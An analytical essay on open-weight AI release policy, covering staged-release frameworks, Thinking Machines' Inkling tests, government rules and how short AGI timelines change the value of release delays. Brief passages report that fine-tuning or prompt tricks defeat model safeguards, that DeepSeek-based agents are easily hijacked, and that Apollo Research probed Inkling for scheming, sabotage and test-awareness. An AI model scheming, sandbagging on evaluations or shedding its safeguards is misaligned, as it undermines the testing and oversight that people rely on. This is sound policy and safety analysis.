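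The choice of test can also make a large gain between releases look small. Suppose an attack on a network takes 20 steps, any failure ends it, and the best open model completes each step 90 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole attack about 12 per cent of the time. Three later releases raise the success rate per step to 93, 96 and 99 per cent, and the success rate for the whole attack rises to about 23, 44 and 82 per cent. A developer that tests only single steps will see three gains of 3 percentage points each.

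*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) acknowledges that small risks add up. It was written for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It recommends that developers periodically review whether the total growth in capability calls for a different threshold. A developer reviewing only its own releases would miss the problem in the example, where each company published only once, so somebody would have to keep a running total for all the companies.

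### When an equal model is already public

Withholding a model protects almost nobody if people can already download one that is just as capable. In the example, a fourth company whose model also led to 77 successes would prevent none of them by keeping it closed, and outside developers would lose a model they could build on. This is a good argument for publishing that model, provided that it and the one already available are equally capable at the dangerous task after fine-tuning and equally easy to run. A model that fits on one graphics card gives a dangerous skill to many more people than Kimi K3 does, even if their test scores are the same.

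The argument is weaker when an equal model is expected but not yet released. Suppose three companies finish similar models in the same month. Each can say that the others will publish anyway, and if all three act on this belief, they make it true. Even if a company is 80 per cent sure that a rival will publish a month later, withholding its own model delays the release of such a model by a month in the likely case and by much longer in the other 20 per cent.

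Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (December 2025) describes how one company's release affects other companies. DeepSeek had published the weights of V3.2 with documentation that mentioned no safety tests before release, although the company may have run some without reporting them. The article said the model was unlikely to be dangerous, but warned that such releases strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners, because there seems to be less reason to hold back a dangerous model if others are going to exist anyway.

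### The tests of Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of a language model called Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's tests and its plans for more dangerous models. Its own staff tested Inkling's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the model could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested how the model responded to requests for harmful content and how it behaved when it could use tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.

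Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations access to the model before the release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous skills in hacking and weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the model to estimate the most harm someone could do with the weights.

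Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its safety test therefore included a comparison and has the same weakness, since a new model can pass by matching existing models even if they are already dangerous. The company wrote that finding a model to be in line with existing ones is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use.

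For riskier models, Thinking Machines proposes several stages before it would publish the weights. Selected defenders could first use the hosted model to find flaws and prepare. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, for example to build a system that detects attacks, while the company monitored them and could end their access. Vetted safety researchers could examine the weights directly, and the public could use a monitored version before the full release.

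Hosted fine-tuning allows more derivative work than ordinary hosted access because users can train the model on their own data. Thinking Machines says it captures most of the benefits of openness, but the company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker. A hospital that cannot let patient records leave its building would get little from hosted fine-tuning.

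Thinking Machines says that access should widen only when the evidence supports it and that the stages need not end with public weights. It has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should stop the process or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has followed its rule. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that releasing Inkling does not commit the company to opening later models.

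### Stricter limits for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability should count as dangerous sooner in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. The owner of a hosted model can assess it together with its filters and monitoring, but the developer of an open model has to consider the most capable version a well-funded group could make from the weights, since that group can publish it.

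The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model in full if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after others alter the model to be harmful. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and staged or restricted access, which can mean hosting the model or giving the weights only to vetted researchers. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model until it has re-evaluated the model. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after publication, the developer can only help others limit the damage.

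A model can move into a lower zone if its developer makes it safer, but a determined user can defeat most safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Leaving the material out of the training data worked much better and did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks, but a user can still give the model the missing information in a prompt or let it search for documents. DeepSeek's option of removing dangerous capabilities from an L3 model is therefore more credible if the company retrains the model than if it alters a finished one.

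The framework comes closer to setting a defensive milestone than DeepSeek's policy does. The zone depends partly on how well society can withstand harm, through measures such as cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so a model too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable later. But Tse and colleagues leave the threshold to an overall judgement, so two developers could look at the same defences and reach different decisions.

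A measurable milestone can still be impossible to reach. Suppose a hosted model finds 400 serious flaws and the developer promises to publish the weights once fixes for 90 per cent of them are running on 90 per cent of the affected systems. Maintainers might write 360 fixes within three months. But if the owners of 15 per cent of the systems never install updates, the fixes will never reach 90 per cent of systems, and the developer can withhold the weights forever. A lower target or a final deadline would solve this, but some systems would still be vulnerable when the weights came out. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers might find with a fine-tuned version of the model.

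The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice and states that Z.ai published the weights only after safety evaluations and preparations were complete. Its source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, about two weeks before the planned release, so it shows what the company intended to do but not what it had finished by the release. Z.ai employees also helped write the framework. Anthropic's tests of the published weights, in which simple techniques defeated the safeguards, are better evidence of what the delay achieved.

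### Downloads for approved users

*Beyond the Binary* proposes an intermediate option for models that are too dangerous for the public but useful to science. Most models could stay fully open. Credentialed researchers could download the riskier ones through a system like UK Biobank's, which controls access to genetic records. Other researchers could run experiments in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can work with a model but can't copy its weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model. The paper does not define numbered tiers.

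Access to genetic records works partly because one stolen record harms a limited number of people. But a single leaked copy of a model's weights ends the restriction for everyone. If each approved user has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent with 20 users and 63 per cent with 1,000. The risk is practical, since LLaMA leaked within about a week. So approved downloads suit small groups, such as auditors, and sandboxes suit larger ones.

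The paper proposes that AI safety institutes develop thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. The institutes would be more independent judges than DeepSeek's committee. Developing the thresholds and tests would take time, however, because the specialists disagree about how urgent the danger is. In separate 2025 reports, the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND agreed that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own. They differed sharply on how worried to be, partly because the National Academies looked mainly at specialised biology software and RAND at general language models.

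### The case for a schedule

All of these rules make it easy for a developer to keep waiting, because a missed test or milestone leaves the model closed. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, would make openness the expected outcome. American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The proposal would require companies that use this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

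The think tank's main argument is that developers cannot plan around American releases because they are voluntary and irregular. A company choosing a base model wants to know that a successor will come, since it will have to repeat its fine-tuning on a newer model. Chinese developers have released models more reliably and on more permissive terms. Among models with over 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese releases carry one of two permissive licences, Apache 2.0 or MIT, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. Several companies can also host the same open model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

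Better American models might improve security as well. In tests by the US government's CAISI in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so the difference is not due to open weights as such. Better security would help businesses protect their own products from manipulation, but it would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone with the weights can remove an American model's safeguards too.

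Safety researchers also gain from regular releases. Thinking Machines says that researchers needed open weights to learn how shallow refusals are. They found, for example, that much of a model's refusal training affects just the first few words of its answer. An indefinite restriction would postpone such discoveries unless the developer gave outside researchers full access.

The evaluation makes the proposal much safer than a calendar alone, but the schedule less certain. If a model fails, either the release is delayed or the evaluators come under pressure to pass it. A company could avoid this problem by publishing weak models that pass easily but few people want. The Manhattan Institute recognises that the releases must be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It argues that some models meet all three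 conditions but concedes that the range may be narrow.

### What governments require

Developers that offer general-purpose models in the European Union have duties under the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. The code's safety chapter lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. A developer could limit hosted access to vetted users, widen access as it monitors use, or initially withhold the model's parameters from download. The code does not require any of these steps or specify what should end a stage.

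*Beyond the Binary* notes that the code focuses on safeguards, documentation and warnings before release because developers cannot easily monitor open models afterward. Tse and colleagues add that developers of open models that pose systemic risk must still run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. A company that significantly changes such a model can become responsible as its provider. In principle, this could cover someone who removes a model's safeguards, but regulators would struggle to find an anonymous hobbyist outside the EU.

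The United States had no legal tool for controlling published weights in August 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted models whose weights were already public. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. By July 2026, the debate in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models from particular countries or labelling their origin. Such measures would treat a harmless Chinese model more strictly than a dangerous American one, so they would not work as a safety rule.

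China's government supports open weights but may soon limit them. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to "encourage open-source" and also warned about the pace of AI's advance, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports. The Jamestown Foundation attributes this support partly to China's shortage of computing power. Developers abroad help improve Chinese models, and domestic chipmakers can adapt their hardware to published weights. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that the government's support is not guaranteed to continue.

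In May 2026 the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of control at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would, in principle, stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

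Neither proposal was law when the Jamestown Foundation reviewed them in August, but the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Chen's tiers also serve a different purpose from DeepSeek's levels. The government might keep a model inside China because it is valuable, even if it poses little danger, and might let a dangerous one circulate among Chinese users. A senior engineer at Z.ai told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little for national security, since few people have the hardware to run them at scale and the United States has stronger models of its own. This argument covers threats to China from rival states, but not from smaller groups that rent hardware or use a compressed copy.

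### Enforcement across companies and borders

DeepSeek, Thinking Machines and Z.ai can change their policies whenever they like. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. A count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, gives some reason for this doubt. It found published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6 per cent) from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The companies may have tested some of the others without publishing the results, and many were probably too weak to need testing.

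Companies can also reach opposite decisions about similar models. *Beyond the Binary* describes how Anthropic decided in 2025 that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons and added protections. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had published, with few restrictions, an update of R1 that scored higher on a general index. The index did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. Without a shared test, nobody could say which company had made the better decision.

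A rule for dangerous models works only if nearly every capable developer follows it. If five companies have equivalent models and each has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent, and one release is enough to make the capability public. Partial compliance can still gain time if the company that breaks the rule is months behind the others, but how much time is enough depends on how fast AI advances.

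Anyone can see when a company publishes weights, so breaches of a promised date or a ban are easy to detect. It is much harder to tell whether a company tested a model properly or invented a safety margin. Punishing a company does not bring published weights back, so an outside body would have to check the evidence before publication. Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, the US government could withdraw antitrust protection from a company that broke the agreement. It could not use this penalty against Chinese companies, or against American ones that never asked for the protection.

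Safety institutes could share tests across borders even without a common law. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, although neither could have stopped the release. *Beyond the Binary* suggests developing common standards through the international network of such institutes. But the institutes have different priorities, and Singapore's appears to focus on how people use AI in particular applications. A Chinese company may also hesitate to give unpublished weights to a British or American agency, and an American company would have the same concern about a Chinese agency.

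Hosting sites are another point of control, since most people get open-weight models from a few of them. Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope could require an independent test report before hosting a model above a certain capability. A developer that refused could still distribute the file elsewhere, but fewer casual users would find it. The sites would also have to check derivatives, which do not always keep the original model's restrictions.

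## What short timelines change

Tests, fixes and comparisons between models all take weeks or months. Some forecasters expect AI that can do most research work within about a year, while others expect comparable systems around 2050. A three-month delay could therefore take up a large or very small share of the time before such systems arrive.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best ones and have no AI. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The project explained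 in August that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the predicted dates too early.

These forecasts have changed quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

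The main reason for the latest change was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. They thought the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the result properly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on tidy test problems. In OpenAI's records of real work, the length of tasks AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

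*My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a middle forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. It puts the chance of AGI at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the median forecast for AGI was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's definition: AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. That is more demanding than replacing the researchers at one AI company, which explains part of the gap. The survey also came before METR's report. The panel may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts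 with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

### What a three-month delay removes

The following example is an illustration with invented growth rates. A developer can publish a model today or in three months, and someone counts its derivatives *T* years from today. If *N*(*t*) is the number of derivatives a model has *t* years after its release, the delay removes this share of them:

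$$L(T)=1-\frac{N(T-0.25)}{N(T)}.$$

| How derivatives grow | Counted after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Doubling every year from an initial group | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Levelling off, as 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*</sup> | 44% | 17% | 4% | Almost nothing |

Whether a delay matters more under short timelines depends on how derivative work grows. If derivatives appear at a constant rate, or their growth levels off, the delay removes a much larger share of them when only a year or two matters. If their number doubles every year, the share removed is the same at any date. Compounding growth and short timelines therefore don't strengthen each other as arguments for early release, though people who favor it sometimes make both. In absolute numbers, a delay removes more compounding work over long periods.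 If a model starts with 100 derivatives and the number doubles every year, the delay removes 64 of them after two years and about 16,000 after ten.

Few base models could keep doubling their number of derivatives for ten years. Qwen gained roughly the same number of new derivatives each day in 2026, and growth in the largest model families eventually slowed, so the other two rows fit the records better.

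Counting derivatives also leaves out how long people use them. If derivatives arrive at a constant rate and people use each one from then on, total use grows with the square of time. A three-month delay then removes 23 per cent of the use over two years and 5 per cent over ten.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful derivatives. If people upload deepfake variants at a constant rate, a three-month delay leaves 12.5 per cent fewer after two years. The usefulness of language models altered to stop refusing requests probably levels off much sooner, because one good altered version is enough for most purposes and someone can make it within days. The delay would postpone misuse of these models by three months, but people would have almost the same choice of altered versions two years later.

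A delay that removes the same share of a model's good and harm does not improve the release. Suppose a model would do 100 units of good and 40 of harm over the next two years, with derivatives of both kinds arriving at a constant rate. Publishing it now has a net benefit of 60 units. Publishing it three months later reduces that to 52.5, because the delay removes an eighth of both the good and the harm. If the harm exceeded the good, the delay would reduce the net damage, but never publishing would avoid all of it.

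To justify the three-month wait, the developer or other people have to use the time to reduce the harm, and the reduction has to be much larger if timelines are short. Over two years, they would have to reduce the harm from 40 units to about 31, or by 21 per cent, to break even. Over ten years, if the totals were the same, a reduction of 4 per cent would be enough.

### Replacement and rivals

Developers usually move to a new base model long before ten years are up. In the earlier example, where a better model replaces the original after nine months, a three-month delay removes a third of the derivatives, whether they are counted after one year or ten. If faster AI progress halved the nine months, the same delay would remove two thirds. So if short timelines bring faster replacement, a delay removes a larger share of a model's derivatives, even when nobody will care about those derivatives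 in 2030.

Developers can make up for much of the derivative work lost to a delay by building on rival models. Suppose they would produce 100 derivatives of a model each month for two years, and a three-month delay prevents 300 of them. If developers make 240 derivatives of a rival's model in the meantime, the field loses only 60, or 2.5 per cent of the 2,400 total. The company that waited may lose far more, because some developers may stay with the rival. If a third of them do, the delayed model gets 1,400 derivatives over the remaining 21 months, instead of the 2,400 it would have had without the delay. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to fear a delay even when the public would lose very little.

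People who make harmful derivatives can switch too. If they make 240 of 300 deepfake variants on the rival's model during the wait, the delay prevents only 60. Both the loss and the protection from a delay are small when a good rival is available, and larger when the withheld model can do something no other open model can.

### Arguments from short timelines

Few people have used timelines to argue for or against publishing weights. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier development, preferably under an international agreement, but that is a separate question from whether to publish weights. The clearest link between AI's pace and the length of release stages comes from Thinking Machines, which wrote in July 2026 that stages must "move quickly enough for defensive learning to remain relevant" but didn't give a number of weeks. Most of the arguments below combine one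 person's forecast with another's view of open weights.

One argument against hurrying is that the benefits of openness take years to mature. Alexander's estimate of the "diffusion gap" supports this premise. The gap is the time between AI that *could* do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that it is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, many uses of today's open models will not have spread by then. Alexander does not apply the estimate to release decisions, and no published argument seems to.

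If timelines are short, openness achieves less before the deadline, but delaying a release can still lose just as much. Suppose outsiders make 100 derivatives a month, each takes a year to become useful, and only the next two years matter. Immediate release gives 1,200 useful derivatives in that time, and release three months later gives 900. If derivatives were useful immediately, the figures would be 2,400 and 2,100. The year-long wait halves the benefit of immediate release, but the three-month delay loses 300 derivatives in both cases. Delay loses nothing only if the benefits would arrive too late anyway. That may be true of new hospital equipment, but not of software tools or safety research that other people can use within weeks.

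One argument for releasing models quickly rests on safety research. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says open-weight models are probably the most important place to apply research on safeguards, and warns that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. If very powerful open models are a year or two away, researchers have little time to find better defences. Casper's summary does not mention timelines, so the conclusion that a delay does more harm when timelines are short is an inference from Casper's view.

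How much a delayed release slows research depends on which models the researchers need. They can use an existing open model to develop a method for resisting fine-tuning and test it on a newer one later. But they need the most capable models to study deception that appears only in those models. If the developer gave them the weights during the delay and let them publish unwelcome results, they would lose little time.

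Defences also take time, which is the basis of Helen Toner's case for adaptation buffers. If AI advances quickly, each month of warning is more valuable, but that does not make a long delay more effective, because substitutes may also arrive sooner. In an example from *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, selected defenders need two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A one-year window then has an 11 per cent chance of success, and an endless one does no better. The paper also proves that the best window shrinks towards zero as substitutes arrive faster, provided that waiting has some drawback.

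*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats staged release as a game in which a laboratory gives a model to a defender immediately and to an adversary after a chosen number of rounds. A longer delay can protect the defender better, but each extra round reduces the laboratory's payoff by the same amount. This is a reasonable simplification when each week of delay resembles the last. It works less well if a successor model is due in ten weeks, because the last few weeks of a long delay may remove nearly all the remaining interest in the current model.

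Thinking Machines says that without strong open models, expertise in training and using AI could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. If AI will soon transform the economy, being left out for a year could matter more. Thinking Machines mentions both the speed of AI progress and the concentration of expertise, but does not claim that one makes the other worse.

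Open weights may do less to spread power than this suggests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies already have internal models more powerful than those they sell. They also have far more computing power than outsiders. Somebody who downloads the best open model gets neither. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open models pose a limited threat of takeover because they lag behind closed ones, provided that companies learn to control the closed ones. The same lag limits how far open models can restrain those companies. If progress at the frontier doubles in speed, a four-month lag means missing as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

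Open weights still let governments inspect models on their own machines and help universities train people who know how these systems work. Keeping weights secret may not stop a powerful state from getting them, in which case secrecy would mostly exclude those who cannot steal them. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies build a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

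### Whether AI speeds up everything equally

Making a derivative, patching a flaw and building a substitute all involve engineering that AI can increasingly do, but they also involve other work. The invented times below show what happens if AI makes the engineering ten times as fast and the other work takes as long as before.

| Task | Engineering | Everything else | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
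| Fine-tuned derivative | 9 days | 1 day of training and checks | 10 days | 1.9 days |
| Patch on most systems | 4 weeks | 6 weeks of testing and installation | 10 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| Substitute for a withheld model | 10 weeks | 10 weeks of training runs | 20 weeks | 11 weeks |

The derivative takes less than a fifth as long as before, while the patch and the substitute take a little more than half as long. The defenders' lead over the substitute falls from 10 weeks to 4.6 weeks, even though AI helped both sides.

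The real proportions are unknown, but AI seems likely to speed up attacks and fine-tuning more than patching. A program can check whether an attack works or a fine-tuned model scores higher, so AI can try thousands of versions. A patch must stop the attack without breaking anything else, and users still have to install it. If Naam is right that AI does much worse at messy real work than on tests, defenders will gain less from AI than attackers, who only need one success.

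Substitutes also have limits. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* lists what someone needs to match Anthropic's Mythos model: trained weights, a set of tools the model can use well, and enough computing power and software to run it. AI can help write the tools, but it cannot quickly supply thousands of processors. The article put the largest open models at around 1 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large, so it needs even more hardware.

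The effect of AI acceleration on a defender-first window depends on whether it speeds up defenders, adversaries or both. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the formula gives defenders a 42 per cent chance of finishing first in a three-month window. If AI doubles the speed of both groups, the chance rises to 60 per cent, because more defenders finish before the release. The developer could then halve the window to about six and a half weeks and keep the original 42 per cent. With a three-month window, the chance is 38 per cent if AI doubles only the adversaries' speed and 65 per cent if it doubles only the defenders' speed.

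Shorter stages are safe only to the extent that defenders have also become faster. METR measured progress at one AI company on well-specified tests, and nobody has measured a similar speedup among the people who install patches.

### When the frontier slows down

Some companies are trying to lengthen the timelines. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. He says the training delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This is evidence that a slowdown can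 help one well-funded company protect itself, but hospitals and volunteer programmers would need their own staff and money to make similar use of the time.

A slowdown at the frontier can shorten the lag between closed and open models and still give defenders more time. Suppose a closed model with a new hacking skill is due on 1 January and an open model with the same skill is due 17 weeks later, but all the leading closed developers pause for six weeks. The effect depends on how much open developers rely on the closed ones, for instance for answers to distil or methods to copy.

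| Open developers | Closed model arrives | Open model arrives | Lag between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause by anyone | Week 0 | Week 17 | 17 weeks |
| Continue as before | Week 6 | Week 17 | 11 weeks |
| Slip by three weeks | Week 6 | Week 20 | 14 weeks |
| Slip by six weeks | Week 6 | Week 23 | 17 weeks |

If the open developers slip by three weeks, everyone has three more weeks to fix old flaws with existing models before the skill is available to download. But defenders who need the new closed model to find the flaws get it six weeks later, so the lag shrinks and they have three weeks less than before. If the open developers do not slip at all, the pause only postpones the danger from the closed model and leaves those defenders with 11 weeks instead of 17.

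Short timelines also affect rules that compare open models with the frontier. Under DeepSeek's policy, an open model moves up to L3 if it catches up because the frontier has paused, and moves down if it falls behind because the frontier is advancing faster. Companies also keep their newest models secret, so the frontier may advance without any change in DeepSeek's measure of it.

### Rules for stages that last weeks

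If powerful AI is a year away, a release stage may have to last only weeks, which is too short to apply all the rules from the previous section.

| What opens the next stage | With weeks available | With years available |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Easy to apply, but may pass before anyone is safer | Cheap if derivatives arrive steadily; can outlast a model's useful life |
| Comparison with existing models | Possible within days for a few tests; the result soon goes out of date | Needs fixed limits, so that successive releases do not keep raising the standard |
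| Safety test | Possible if testers have their methods and access ready | Testers can study more kinds of harm and repeat the work |
| Defensive milestone | Rarely possible if the work starts with the model | Possible, with a final deadline in case some users never install the fixes |

UK AISI and CAISI needed about a week for a few hacking tests of Kimi K3, and OpenAI allowed about three weeks for its last tests of gpt-oss. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than many stages would last. Some of the time in any such study goes into arranging access and learning how the company works. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which could let them start the next study sooner. Anthropic still decides what they may see and publish.

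Milestones tied to the flaws one model discovers are the hardest to reach quickly, since maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw. Milestones for general readiness could work, because defenders can start on them before the model exists. Examples are the number of days a browser fix takes to reach most users after it appears in public code, or the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. A developer could check these figures on the day it finishes training. If they are poor, three more weeks will probably not improve them much, and the developer will have to decide whether the model is safe to publish without those defences.

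New institutions would take longer still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that politics moves far more slowly than AI. A licensing authority or an international testing standard that takes three years to set up could be valuable if AGI arrives in 2034 or 2050, but would be no use if it arrives in 2027. Until such institutions exist, companies, hosting sites and existing safety institutes would have to apply whatever rules there are. Bengio and colleagues, however, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people unprotected. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

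### Choices that work on either timeline

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gives a useful standard for choosing under this uncertainty. A plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. A one-year defender-first window with no way to end early fails this standard because, on the AI Futures Project's forecast, the superhuman researcher may arrive before the window closes. Publishing untested weights because time is short also fails. If AGI arrives in 2050 and derivatives accumulate steadily until then, three months of testing would have reduced their number by only about 1 per cent, while the developer could not undo a bad release.

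Some preparation makes sense on either timeline. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, which adds nothing to the wait at release. They can arrange for outsiders to fine-tune and attack the model as soon as training ends. They can also publish low-risk data sets, tools and training recipes so that other people can build on an older model while they wait for the new weights. Software companies can deliver fixes to users faster, which helps against attacks from closed models, open models and humans.

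A short stage with a review at the end also works whether AI progress is fast or slow. After three weeks, say, the developer would either widen access or publish what evidence is still missing and who is collecting it. If progress is fast, the review prevents a forgotten condition from keeping a harmless model closed for most of its useful life. If progress is slow, the developer can extend the stage for a serious risk and lose little derivative work. Someone outside the company would have to check the reasons for each extension, because a developer that wants to keep selling hosted access could keep asking for more time.
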